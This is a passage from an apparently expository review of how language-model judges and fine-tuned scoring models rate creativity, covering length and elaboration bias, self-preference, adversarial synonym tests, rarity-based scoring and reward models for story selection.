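Developers also fine-tune language models to judge chatbots' answers. A user may then ask for a different kind of verdict, such as a grade from a model that learned to choose between two answers. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four such judges on one another's test data in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*.

JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on verdicts from GPT-4, and PandaLM on verdicts from GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues list human annotation only for Auto-J. The other three are therefore proxies for another model's verdicts rather than for human judgement, and they can inherit that model's errors as well as add their own.

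| Judge | JudgeLM's test: choosing between answers | PandaLM's test: choosing between answers | Prometheus's test: grading (Pearson's r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82% | 68% | .40 |
| PandaLM | 66% | 69% | .42 |
| Auto-J | 78% | 72% | .61 |
| Prometheus | 25% | 29% | .86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84% | 76% | .74 |

GPT-4 also supplied the reference judgements for the first and third tests, which may favour it and the judges that learned from it. People supplied them for PandaLM's test, where Auto-J did better than PandaLM. Judges that choose between answers thus transferred fairly well to other collections of pairs. The large losses occurred when the format changed. Prometheus had learned to grade single answers, and its score on JudgeLM's test rose from 25% to 54% when the researchers had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades.

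Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", a model that performs only the task in its training data. As evidence, they cite three models of different designs that they trained on the same verdicts, one about 20 times smaller than the others. All three had an accuracy of 81% or 82% on JudgeLM's test, and their verdicts agreed with each other more than with GPT-4's. This shows that the training data mattered more than the base model, but the larger models may still have had their general abilities, since any models that fit the same verdicts well will give similar verdicts.

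When researchers asked Auto-J to look specifically for factual errors in answers to questions, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 60% under its original, general instructions, so the new instructions did not help. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time. The fine-tuned judges also did worse than guessing on pairs in which the wrong answer was longer or more polished. They were right 17% to 47% of the time on these pairs, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4.

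These models had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on a narrow set of tasks. Later developers broadened the training. Prometheus 2, released in 2024, combines the weights of a model trained to grade single answers with those of a model trained to choose between two. This addresses the loss from a change of format, but Prometheus 2 still depends on GPT-4's verdicts because it too was trained on them.

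## Scoring machine-written text with models trained on human-written text

Ocsai was trained to score creativity using answers that people wrote. Researchers now also use it to score answers from language models, often to test whether the models are more original than people. Machine answers tend to be longer. A student who thinks of planting something in a shoe may just write "flower pot", whereas a chatbot often names its idea and then describes it. In one machine answer that Domanti and colleagues quote from an earlier study, the model proposes a "Portable Zen Garden" and then mentions fine sand, pebbles, a rake made from toothpicks and instant relaxation.

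### How a useful clue becomes a bias

Psychologists score the amount of detail in an answer, which they call elaboration, separately from originality. In human-written answers, the more detailed ones are often also more original. A scoring model learns any preference for length that its raters share, but it can also learn to reward detail when the raters don't, because detail helps it predict how original an answer is.

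Suppose originality and length both have a variance of 1 in people's answers and correlate at .5, and raters respond only to originality. The model can't read originality exactly. From the meaning of the words it gets a signal S, which is the true originality plus noise with a variance of 1. The best linear prediction from S and the length L, both measured from their averages, is

prediction = .43 S + .29 L

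Adding length to S raises the prediction's correlation with originality from .71 to .76, so a developer who tests both versions on held-out human answers will prefer the one that uses length.

Now the same model scores machine answers that are no more original than the human ones but three standard deviations longer. On average it overrates them by about .86 standard deviations (3 × .29). Scoring more answers doesn't reduce this error, and the developer could not have detected it with the held-out data, because length did predict originality in those answers.

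### Ideas for a shoe and a fork

Domanti and colleagues looked for such a bias in the 4,813 answers about a shoe and a fork. The two human raters did not know which answers came from students and which from ChatGPT-4o. Three models scored the same answers: Ocsai 1.6, CLAUS, and ChatGPT-4o itself. ChatGPT-4o received the same instructions as the human raters.

For each scorer, the researchers averaged that scorer's ratings of each student and split the students at the median into a higher and a lower creative half. The human raters scored ChatGPT between the two halves, while all three models scored it above both.

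The researchers then cut each answer down to its core idea and had the models score it again. This time all three models scored the higher half of the students above ChatGPT, although for Ocsai the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .051). Ocsai and CLAUS still scored ChatGPT above the lower half, while ChatGPT-4o gave ChatGPT and the lower half about the same average score.

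The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column compares ChatGPT with all the students, using the simple average of the two halves.

| Scorer | Text scored | ChatGPT's answers | Lower half of students | Higher half of students | ChatGPT's lead over all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Whole answers | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 | −.05 |
| Ocsai | Whole answers | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 | .21 |
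| Ocsai | Core ideas | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 | .14 |
| CLAUS | Whole answers | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 | .29 |
| CLAUS | Core ideas | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 | −.01 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Whole answers | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 | .77 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Core ideas | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 | −.35 |

Domanti and colleagues conclude that the models' preference for machine answers disappears once elaboration is controlled. That fits CLAUS, whose preference vanishes, and ChatGPT-4o, whose preference reverses, but not Ocsai, which keeps two-thirds of its preference when the students are pooled. The pooled figure is a simple average, which assumes that both halves of the students gave about the same number of answers. The result hardly depends on this, because Ocsai's preference would vanish only if the higher half had given more than nine-tenths of the students' answers.

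The reversal in Ocsai's ranking comes largely from how the students were divided. After the cut, ChatGPT's average fell by .10, the higher half's rose by .10 and the lower half's fell by .16. The students' overall average barely changed, but the gap between the halves widened from .08 to .34.

Splitting students into halves by the same scores that are then compared makes some gap inevitable. Ocsai's scores for students' answers have a standard deviation of about .6, and each student gave about 16 answers. Even if all the students were equally original, a split at the median would put the "higher" half about .24 points above the "lower" one by chance. The gap of .08 for whole answers is oddly small by this estimate, so the halves may not have been formed in the same way both times. ChatGPT's 81 chats were never divided, so its average includes chats that scored low by chance as well as chats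 that scored high by chance.

### What the human ratings can and cannot settle

The human raters judged only whole answers, so there is no human standard for the models' scores of the core ideas. People might also have scored ChatGPT's ideas lower after the cut. "Portable Zen Garden" leaves out what the shoe is for, and a rater who looks for cleverness could reasonably score the full version higher. A lower score after the cut can therefore mean that the model had overvalued the detail, or that some of the originality was in the detail.

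The human ratings of the whole answers also varied little. Of the 4,813 answers, 94% scored exactly 2.0, so the raters' ranking of the three groups depends on the roughly 290 others. ChatGPT's lead over the lower half of the students was .03 points (p = .048). The two raters' reliability was high (.93), but with so many identical scores it mostly reflects agreement about the few exceptions.

People gave a score between 4 and 5 to 13 of the students' 1,265 answers (about 1%) and 6 of ChatGPT's 3,548 (about 0.2%). The numbers are small, but the students seem to have had outstanding ideas more often than ChatGPT did.

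Ocsai's scores correlated with the human ratings at .28 across all answers and at .59 on the students' answers alone. This difference is not a reliable measure of how badly Ocsai handles machine text, because people gave 98% of ChatGPT's answers a score between 1 and 2, and so little variation lowers a correlation. The models also scored ChatGPT's answers higher than the students', which the human raters did not, and this would lower the overall correlation further.

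The students also spoke their answers, which an experimenter transcribed from recordings, whereas ChatGPT's answers were written. Some of the difference between the two sets of texts may therefore come from the difference between speech and writing. ChatGPT's lead in the models' scores might have been smaller if the students had typed their answers.

### Conflicting results on length

An experiment by Min Tang and colleagues, described in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025), gives clearer evidence of a bias because people and Ocsai scored the same texts. The researchers had 202 university students in Germany work with another student, with Google or with ChatGPT. The tasks included finding uses for a pair of trousers and a fork, and imagining a world without food. Human judges rated the student pairs' ideas as the most original, but Ocsai gave higher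 scores to the ideas produced with ChatGPT.

Tang and colleagues found that the automatic scores depended heavily on length. They used the term "elaboration bias" for an automatic scorer's tendency to overvalue long, detailed answers. When they controlled statistically for the number of characters, ChatGPT's advantage disappeared, according to Dolan, or was significantly reduced, according to Domanti and colleagues. This control can overcorrect, because it also removes any real advantage that goes with length. But the human judges had read the full-length answers and still preferred those of the student pairs.

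Arora, Thabane and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Generative artificial intelligence models outperform students on divergent and convergent thinking assessments*, which compared 46 people with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0. Both the average and the best machine ideas were significantly more original than the human ones. As Domanti and colleagues explain, Ocsai scored only the core ideas of the machine answers, so long descriptions cannot account for the difference.

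Domanti and colleagues contrast their result with Arora and colleagues', but their data agree with it when the students are pooled. In both studies, Ocsai gives machine ideas higher average scores than human ideas, even without the descriptions. The studies appear to disagree because Arora and colleagues compared the machines with all the human participants, while Domanti and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the better and worse halves of their students separately.

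Cutting an answer to its core idea is also a different correction from subtracting the effect of its length. "Portable Zen Garden" is only three words long, but it is still a neat label like those used in advertising. A student with the same idea might write "put sand in it and rake it". If Ocsai scores the label higher, neither removing the description nor adjusting for length will remove that advantage.

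Rewording the answers can test for this. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban reworded answers from seven language models to be less wordy while keeping the core ideas. They scored both versions with Ocsai, CLAUS and two measures of semantic distance, and compared them with answers from 30 people. The original machine answers outscored the human answers by a median of d = 1.46, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. After rewording, the median difference was .80.

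If the scores are bell-shaped, a random machine answer scores higher than a random human one about 85% of the time before rewording and 71% after it. A good part of the machine answers' lead therefore came from style. The remaining .80 could be real originality, or it could come from a feature of machine writing that survived the rewording. Automatic scores alone can't distinguish the two, because any remaining bias would affect them too, so people would have to rate the reworded answers.

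### Claims that AI is more creative than people

Elaboration bias makes some well-known comparisons harder to interpret. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 people on three tests and found GPT-4 more creative on each, after controlling for the number of answers. GPT-4's answers were also more elaborate, so its higher originality scores on tests with free-form answers may partly reflect how the scoring method treats detail.

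In the divergent association task, one of the three tests, the test-taker lists ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and a program calculates the semantic distance between them. *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* (op 't Hof, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites another study in which ChatGPT outperformed people on this task. Elaboration can't explain ChatGPT's higher scores, because the answers are single words. But a language model with a huge vocabulary can produce unrelated words without having a clever idea.

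*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* reports that language models outscore the average person in most independent comparisons, by roughly .5 to 2.6 standard deviations. It adds that the lead depends partly on how many answers the models give, and that the best people still do better. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation*, whose title is less favourable to AI, describes an analysis of 115 results from 17 experiments. The analysis covered ratings of usefulness as well as originality, and some participants were professional designers or other experts.

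The early comparisons that included human raters found a smaller difference. In *Artificial muses* (2023), human judges and a trained scoring model independently rated ideas from six chatbots and from people, and neither found a qualitative difference between the chatbots' ideas and the people's. The study also found that 9.4% of the people were more creative than GPT-4, the best chatbot.

People working with a chatbot can also look more creative than they are. *Creative or Uncreative Partner* compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs made up of a person and GPT-4o, on an unusual-uses task and a short-story task. The apparent advantage of working with GPT-4o came mainly from its wordiness, and people's own answers were less creative with GPT-4o than with a human partner.

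These comparisons tested models such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they provide little evidence of how original current models' ideas are. A newer model could be much more original than ChatGPT-4o and still score higher than it deserves because of the way it writes. Researchers need blind human ratings of at least a sample of the answers before claiming that machines are more original than people.

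### Whether "self-preference" is the right name

Domanti and colleagues call the models' preference for ChatGPT's answers a self-preference bias. The term fits ChatGPT-4o, which scored its own answers. It fits Ocsai 1.6 less well, since that model is built on GPT-4o mini and is only related to ChatGPT-4o. It doesn't fit CLAUS, which is built on XLM-RoBERTa, a model from a different family.

CLAUS had the strongest preference for ChatGPT's text, although it should have had the weakest if models favoured text because it was their own. The three models' scores had very different spreads, so the leads in the table are easier to compare in standard deviations. For whole answers, ChatGPT's lead over the students was about 1.0 standard deviation with CLAUS, .8 with ChatGPT-4o and .4 with Ocsai. A shared tendency to score detailed, polished text highly explains this order better than how closely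 each model is related to ChatGPT.

A proper test of self-preference needs at least two models that each write and score. Let S_A(B) be the average score that model A gives to model B's texts. The quantity of interest is

[S_A(A) − S_A(B)] − [S_B(A) − S_B(B)]

If A's texts are simply better, or more detailed in a way that both models score highly, the two brackets are equal and the result is zero. The result is positive if each model gives its own texts relatively higher scores than the other model gives them. Domanti and colleagues had only one machine author, so they could not calculate this.

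A researcher worried about true self-preference can use one company's model to score text from another company's model, but this won't help if all the available models give higher scores to the same style.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) provides evidence of a shared style preference in stories. People and a prompted judge rated 100 human-written stories and 100 stories written by five language models, without being told who wrote them. People rated the machine stories higher for authenticity and elaboration, but their creativity ratings did not differ significantly, averaging 3.27 for the machine stories and 3.16 for the human ones.

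The prompted judge gave every story from all five models a perfect 5 for creativity, while the human stories averaged 4.90. Because it gave full marks to five different models, it was not singling out its own work, although Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference too. The creativity gap of .10 points is no larger than the human raters' gap of .11, but the judge couldn't have rated the machine stories any higher. Its preference is easier to see in novelty, where it rated the machine stories .70 points above the human ones and people rated them .15 points above.

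The study also points to two possible causes. The prompted judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to its ratings of elaboration, whereas people's were more closely related to their ratings of novelty, originality and surprise. The judge also gave higher ratings to stories with low perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words are under the model. Language models write by choosing words with high probability, so a judge with this tendency would favour machine stories even without recognizing its own writing.

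Models do not always prefer machine writing. Op 't Hof and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5, the Chinese chatbot Kimi, and students in China and the Netherlands rate stories written by the same four kinds of author. The chatbots showed no preference on originality but rated the machine stories as more appropriate. The human raters rated the human stories as more original. The study used only 16 stories, four from each kind of author, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have produced these differences.

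Some people also prefer machine-written text. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), which included stories by 60 language models, experts rated the human stories as more creative. Non-experts and language models both tended to rate the machine stories higher, and both sets of ratings were closely related to simple measures of vocabulary, such as the number of different words. A scoring model trained on non-experts' ratings could therefore learn to score machine stories higher and would agree well with its raters. Whether this is an error depends on whose judgement the scores are meant to represent.

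### Preferences between stories on Reddit

In LitBench, Fein and colleagues removed the effect of story length before training. They took stories from a Reddit forum where users reply to each other's writing prompts with stories and readers vote for the ones they like. They paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as preferred.

Votes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They left out stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs in which the votes differed by less than 25%. They kept only pairs in which the winning story had appeared later than the losing one. An earlier story has more time to collect votes, so a later one that overtakes it is probably better.

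The longer story had won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a model could have reached 65% accuracy by always choosing the longer one. Fein and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in length and discarded some of those in which the longer story had won, until longer and shorter winners were equally common in each group. This removes about 30 of every 100 pairs and leaves 35 in which the longer story won and 35 in which the shorter one did.

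Balancing removes the relation between length and votes, whatever its cause. This removes a bias if readers like long stories only because they are long. But if better writers also tend to write more, balancing discards real information, and a model trained on the balanced data may score long stories slightly too low. Balancing is probably still worthwhile for a model that will have to score wordy machine text.

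Fein and colleagues tested the effect of the filters by training the same small model on less carefully filtered data and evaluating it on the balanced pairs. Without length balancing, the model had more than a million training pairs, but its accuracy levelled off at 70% and it strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%. The final training set gave better results than either, with only 43,827 pairs.

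The best fine-tuned models were right on 78% of the 2,480 held-out pairs, compared with 73% for the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small open models used as prompted judges were right only 56% to 60% of the time. With that many pairs, a five-point difference is unlikely to be luck. The test stories were newer than the training stories but came from the same forum, so the fine-tuned models had the advantage of having learned what its readers vote for. The prompted judges date from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and are well behind today's models.

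### The best and worst of 64 machine stories

Fein and colleagues also tested their model on machine-written stories. For each of 40 prompts, they generated 64 stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and ranked them with a fine-tuned scoring model with 8 billion parameters. They then asked 46 participants to choose the better of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories, with 10 to 13 participants judging each pair. Participants chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked story 41% of the time.

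The researchers take this as confirmation that the model generalizes to new stories. The result supports that conclusion only weakly, because participants compared the stories the model scored highest and lowest, which should be easy to tell apart. If the model's scores are normally distributed, the highest of 64 is on average about 4.7 standard deviations above the lowest, roughly four times the average difference of 1.1 between two stories picked at random.

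Suppose the model's scores correlate at .5 with the quality of the stories, and a single reader's judgement is half quality and half personal taste (a reliability of .5, as in earlier examples). The scores would then match a reader's preference on about 62% of random pairs, which is mediocre, but readers would choose the highest-scored story over the lowest-scored one about 89% of the time. The participants did so 58% of the time, excluding the few undecided answers. With the other assumptions unchanged, this corresponds to a correlation of only about .09 between the model's scores and quality.

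The model may not be quite as bad as this suggests. Stories written by one or two language models for the same prompt are probably much more alike than stories by different Reddit users. If all 64 are about equally good, even a perfect model could find only small differences, and personal taste would decide most of the votes. The number of participants who agreed on each pair would help to check this. An even split on most pairs would mean that the stories were about equally good, but if most participants agreed on a story the model didn't choose, the model was wrong.

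The participants were also paid workers from the United States and Britain, who may not like the same stories as Reddit users. The result is uncertain because the roughly 460 votes were spread over 40 pairs, and votes on the same pair are not independent. A few pairs with a clear winner could shift the total by several percentage points.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs, so the fine-tuned model still did better. But the fine-tuned model's score of 78% on Reddit stories did not predict its performance here well, even though its developers had already accounted for length. This matters to developers who use such preferences to train story generators, because those generators produce the kind of text on which the model was weakest.

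### Changing the words but not the idea

Comparisons between human and machine authors change many things at once, whereas in an adversarial test, researchers alter a text slightly, in a way that should not affect its rating, to see whether this misleads the model. Automatic scoring systems in education often fail such tests. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, note that these systems often match or outperform trained raters but have frequently proved vulnerable to features unrelated to the skill being tested.

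*Assessing the robustness of automated scoring of divergent thinking tasks* tests the scoring of uses people suggested for a brick and a paperclip. Hilker, Forthmann and Doebler replaced words in people's answers with synonyms and counted the new version as an adversarial example if its score changed by at least as much as the model's usual error. They found such an example for 42% of 2,690 different answers. The altered answers scored slightly higher on average than the originals.

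The paper's supplementary material repeats the test with different word vectors and lists the largest changes in score. Replacing "armor" with "armour", which no rater would treat as a different idea, lowered the score by .85 points, and replacing "weight" with "weighting" raised it by .80. Among the examples that changed a single word, 22% kept the stem and changed only the word's form.

In other examples, the replacement changes the meaning of the answer, so a different score may be right. The largest change in score, 1.20 points, came from replacing "digging" with "compass", because a dictionary lists both as words for understanding something. "Chair" became "electric chair", a much less plausible use for a brick. The 42% is the share of answers for which at least one synonym misled the model, not the share of synonyms that did.

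The model in these tests was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It received a separate, fixed vector for each word. A fine-tuned language model uses context and has probably learned in pre-training that "armor" and "armour" mean the same thing, so it should be harder to mislead in this way. But length and polish may mislead it more easily, as Huang and colleagues found with fine-tuned judges of chatbots.

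Hilker and colleagues also added adversarial examples to the training data. Training on 500 of them reduced the model's typical error on the others from about .80 to .49 points, close to its error of .42 to .45 on ordinary answers left out of training. But the original versions of the altered answers were in the training data with the same ratings, so the model had already learned the right score for a nearly identical answer.

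## What a single creativity score leaves out

The problems described so far all involve differences between predicted and human ratings. Even a model that predicted the raters' average exactly for every text would still give each text a single number based on that text alone, which can't capture everything people mean by creativity.

### One idea from a thousand people

Whether an idea is new depends on what other people have thought of, and a scoring model doesn't receive that information. If 1,000 people suggest grinding a brick into powder to make paint, and the model predicts a rating of 4.2, all 1,000 get a 4.2. Another 1,000 people who each suggest a different idea of the same quality would also average 4.2.

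The score doesn't change over time either. Suppose only one person in a group of 200 thinks of making paint. A video about homemade pigments then becomes popular, and 50 people in next year's group of 200 suggest it. The idea is now one of the most common, but the model still predicts 4.2.

Research funders have a practical interest in this kind of novelty. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes an analysis of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from two US funding agencies. The analysis found that the growing use of language models had led to more generic ideas, which often repeated earlier projects. A reviewer who read only one of these proposals might well think it original.

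Human raters share this limitation to some extent. A rater who scores 3,000 answers in random order can't keep count of them all, and one who reads a single answer has no others to count. But raters have read "doorstop" many times, and under Guilford's guidelines they should value ideas that few people have. Their ratings therefore include a guess at how common an idea is, and a model trained on those ratings learns to make a similar guess.

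The model's guess at a human rating may be good enough for a new class of students much like the earlier ones. It is less useful when the population changes, or when the answers are more alike than usual, as 1,000 answers from one chatbot might be. A panel that follows Amabile's method compares the products in a batch, so it at least has a chance of noticing when many answers repeat an idea, such as 20 suggestions about paint.

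### Counting how many people had an idea

Researchers can measure rarity directly by counting, but they must first decide which answers express the same idea. For example, "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight" should count as one idea. *MUSESCORER* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) automates this step with a prompted language model.

MuseScorer processes the answers to a prompt one at a time. For each answer, it finds the ten existing groups of ideas that are closest in meaning, using vectors much like those used to measure semantic distance. The language model then checks whether the answer rephrases the idea in one of these groups. If so, the answer joins that group; otherwise, it starts a new one. The system needs no human ratings, and it doesn't measure how good an idea is.

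Once the groups exist, there are several ways to turn them into scores. Let N be the number of people in the study and m the number who had a particular idea. Bangash and colleagues compare four formulas, which would give these results for some uses of a brick in a group of 200:

| Idea | m | 1 − m/N | 1/m | 1 if nobody else had it | Points by share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | 60 | .70 | .02 | 0 | 0 |
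| Paint | 5 | .975 | .20 | 0 | 2 |
| Bed warmer | 2 | .99 | .50 | 0 | 3 |
| "Brick the Tuesday" | 1 | .995 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the last column, ideas get 3 points if at most 1% of people gave them, 2 points if up to 3% did, 1 point if up to 10% did, and none otherwise. Bangash and colleagues found this scoring the most robust of the four. They average the points over each person's answers to a prompt, so a list doesn't score high just for being long.

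The bottom row of the table shows the main weakness of counting. A meaningless answer that nobody else gave gets the highest score under every formula. Rarity is therefore useful only after someone has removed the nonsense answers, or alongside another score that penalizes them.

The points also depend on the size of the group. With fewer than 100 people, no idea can earn 3 points, because even one person is more than 1% of the group. With 305 people, an idea can come from three of them and still earn 3 points.

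Bangash and colleagues used five collections of answers to the alternate uses task, with 16,294 ideas from 1,143 people. Two research assistants had independently grouped the ideas in one collection, which had 5,703 ideas from 109 people. The other four had no human groupings, so the evidence on agreement with people comes only from that one.

The researchers measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The assistants reached .66 with each other. MuseScorer reached .59 with one of them, and the best conventional clustering method reached .39. People evidently differ about what counts as the same idea, since one assistant formed about 400 groups per prompt and the other about 231.

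People's originality scores based on MuseScorer's groups correlated at .89 with their scores based on one assistant's groups, while scores based on the two assistants' groups correlated with each other at .77. The .89 is probably a little high, because the researchers chose the best of five versions of MuseScorer using the same 109 people. The other four reached .78 to .83.

The two sets of scores also differed by an average of 1.42 points on a scale from 0 to 15. Bangash and colleagues see no systematic trend in the difference, and the gap did hardly change between low and high scores. But even a constant gap matters when comparing a MuseScorer score with one based on human grouping, so the system is better suited to ranking people within a study.

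The other four collections contain human ratings. Across people, rarity correlated with these ratings at .77, .54 and .42 in the three collections rated for creative quality, and at .42 in the one rated for originality. A correlation of .42 means that rarity accounts for about 18% of the variation in the ratings. Noise lowers these correlations, but raters also look for remoteness and cleverness, which a rare idea can lack.

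Bangash and colleagues also note that they tested only the alternate uses task, that the cut-offs of 1%, 3% and 10% are conventions from earlier research, and that differences in wording between cultures may affect the grouping.

Scoring answers one at a time also misses the variety within a person's list, which psychologists call flexibility. Someone who suggests using a shoe as a bed for a hamster, then for a mouse, then for a gerbil may get the same average rating as someone with three unrelated ideas. *Scoring divergent thinking tests* (Reiter-Palmon, Forthmann and Barbot, 2019) treats the choice between scoring single answers and scoring a person's whole set of ideas as one of the main decisions in designing a test.

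### Original and useful

Researchers usually expect a creative idea to be useful as well as original. Ocsai predicts only originality, so the hovering brick described earlier can score very well. Ignoring usefulness may be harmless in a test of imagination, but it matters when someone needs a solution.

In the creative problem-solving task, people read about a realistic dilemma and write a solution. In one scenario, a coworker's roommate is causing trouble at work and may cost both of them their jobs. Suppose raters score four solutions separately for originality and for quality, meaning how well the solution would work:

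| Solution | Originality | Quality | Average | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage a fake alien landing to scare the roommate away | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Talk to the roommate | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Offer the roommate a trial shift | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Hire an actor to play a customer who complains | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 10 | 2 |

The first three solutions have the same average. Of these, the trial shift has the highest product and the highest lower score, but only one of those two measures ranks the actor above it. Which measure to use depends on how far great originality can make up for a poor chance of success. With a single overall rating, raters make that choice themselves, and each may make it differently.

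When a model scores originality and effectiveness separately, users can decide how to combine the two. Luchini, who led the study of five-sentence stories, also led the development of CPS-AI, a model fine-tuned to score solutions this way. It is available online through Penn State's *Assessment of Creative Problem Solving*, where users upload problems and solutions and receive both scores on a scale from −2 to 2. Multiplying these scores directly would be a mistake, because an unoriginal, ineffective solution with −2 on both would get 4, the same as a solution with 2 on both.

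Originality alone is hard to predict on new problems. An earlier model for this task, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, had a correlation of .41 with experts' originality ratings on problems outside its training data, according to *The creative psychometric item generator* (Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues, 2024). If scores and ratings are bell-shaped, the model would put about 63% of pairs of solutions in the right order. The RoBERTa metaphor model had a correlation of .68 on unseen prompts. A solution's originality may depend more than a metaphor's on the details of the situation, which differ from one problem to the next.

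The same paper uses the originality model to develop new problems for the test. Language models write problems and solve them, and the problems whose solutions have the highest predicted originality serve as examples for the next round. Predicted originality rose over five rounds, more than doubling in some cases. But the procedure didn't score how well the solutions would work, so the new problems could simply be ones that invite far-fetched solutions, such as alien landings.

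### Eleven ratings of a story

Stories have qualities besides originality and usefulness, and a model may predict some better than others. In the study that found a prompted judge's preference for machine-written stories, Tutone and colleagues had 115 people rate stories on eleven dimensions, including authenticity, elaboration, fluency (how smoothly the story reads), surprise, value and overall creativity.

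Whether the machine-written or human-written stories rated higher depended on the dimension. People rated the machine-written stories .37 points higher for elaboration but .13 points lower for surprise, the only dimension on which the human-written stories scored higher. The difference in surprise could easily be due to chance. The prompted judge, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, rated the machine-written stories higher even for surprise.

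Tutone and colleagues also compared the judge's ratings with people's on the 100 human-written stories alone, to exclude the effect of its bias toward machine writing. Of the eleven dimensions, elaboration had the highest Kendall's tau, at .31. Tau was .23 for creativity and .01 for surprise. The correlations for surprise, effectiveness, novelty and usefulness were not statistically significant.

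Elaboration may be easier to predict than surprise because the detail is in the text, while surprise depends on what a reader expected. The judge's creativity ratings for the human-written stories were also close to the maximum, which left little room to rank them.

Noise in the human ratings accounts for some of the low agreement. Each story had only about 2.2 ratings. If one reader was as reliable as a single student in the poetry study described earlier (.12), even a perfect predictor would reach a tau of only about .32. If one reader was as reliable as a single poet (.33), it could reach about .51. Compared with these limits, .31 for elaboration is respectable and .23 for creativity is weaker but not negligible. The .01 for surprise is harder to explain by noise, unless readers hardly agreed about surprise at all.

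Translation may have added to the disagreement. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was partly judging a language model's prose.

Automatic metrics did worse than the judge. Tutone and colleagues tested seven, using Spearman's rank correlation (Pearson's r calculated on ranks), and most correlations were between −.2 and .2. The Creativity Index, which was made to measure creativity, gives a higher score to stories with fewer phrases of five to twelve words that also occur in a huge collection of web text. Its correlation with rated creativity was .07.

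The Creativity Index compares a story with what others have written, which a scoring model can't do. But it compares only wording, and a writer can tell a very old story in new sentences. MuseScorer tries to avoid this problem by grouping answers by idea, which is much easier for uses of a brick than for plots.

Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words are, correlated at −.23 with people's ratings of effectiveness, so readers slightly preferred more predictable stories. The strongest positive correlation, .29, was between elaboration and repetitive grammar.

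Tutone and colleagues conclude that prompted judges are fundamentally unreliable for assessing creativity without human involvement. But they tested only one judge, which was already well behind the best models when the study appeared, so their evidence for such a general claim is weak. They also didn't test any fine-tuned scoring models, so the study doesn't show how well those would do on the eleven dimensions. Luchini and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached correlations of at least .72, but it predicted only originality, and the stories were much shorter.

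An earlier study, *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), reached a similar conclusion about prompted judges, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Ten creative writing experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. Stories by professionals passed 84.7% of the tests on average, while those by early chatbots passed between 9% and 30%. When three language models applied the same tests, their answers had about zero correlation with the experts' answers. Readers in the 2026 study found human and machine stories much closer in quality, but the machine stories came from newer models, and most of the readers were not experts on fiction.

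### When one narrow score is enough

A score that covers only originality can still be the right tool if researchers measure the other qualities separately. In *Effects of an open-label placebo on divergent thinking performance*, the researchers discarded repeated, incomplete and senseless answers, used Ocsai to score the rest for originality, and averaged the scores of each person's three most original answers for each object. Two people counted the answers and the categories they fell into. Ocsai therefore didn't have to detect nonsense or measure variety, and the researchers didn't need to know how many other people had each idea.

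Separate scores for every quality also have a cost, because the difference between two scores is usually less reliable than either of them. If originality and quality each have a reliability of R, the same variance, and a correlation of c with each other, the reliability of the difference is

(R − c) / (1 − c)

If the originality and usefulness scores each have a reliability of .8 and correlate at .6, the difference between them has a reliability of only .5. A teacher could then rely fairly well on either score, but much less on the finding that a pupil's ideas are more original than useful.

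The same trade-off appears in the 2023 study. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with a Fleiss' kappa of .41 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Their totals over all 14 tests correlated at .69. The two statistics aren't directly comparable, but totals average out some of the disagreement about individual tests.

Separate scores also add little if the model doesn't distinguish between the qualities, and Laverghetta and colleagues found this problem in prompted judges of design solutions. When Tutone and colleagues asked their judge for all eleven ratings at once, the ratings were too closely correlated. They switched to a separate run for each dimension, which stops one rating from influencing the next but can't guarantee that the judge is measuring eleven different things.

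## Using the score to select text or train a generator

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n texts, say 64 stories, and the user keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. This method and training the generator on the scores both depend on how accurate the reward model is for the texts it scores highest, and an ordinary test set contains few of those.

### Choosing the best of many texts

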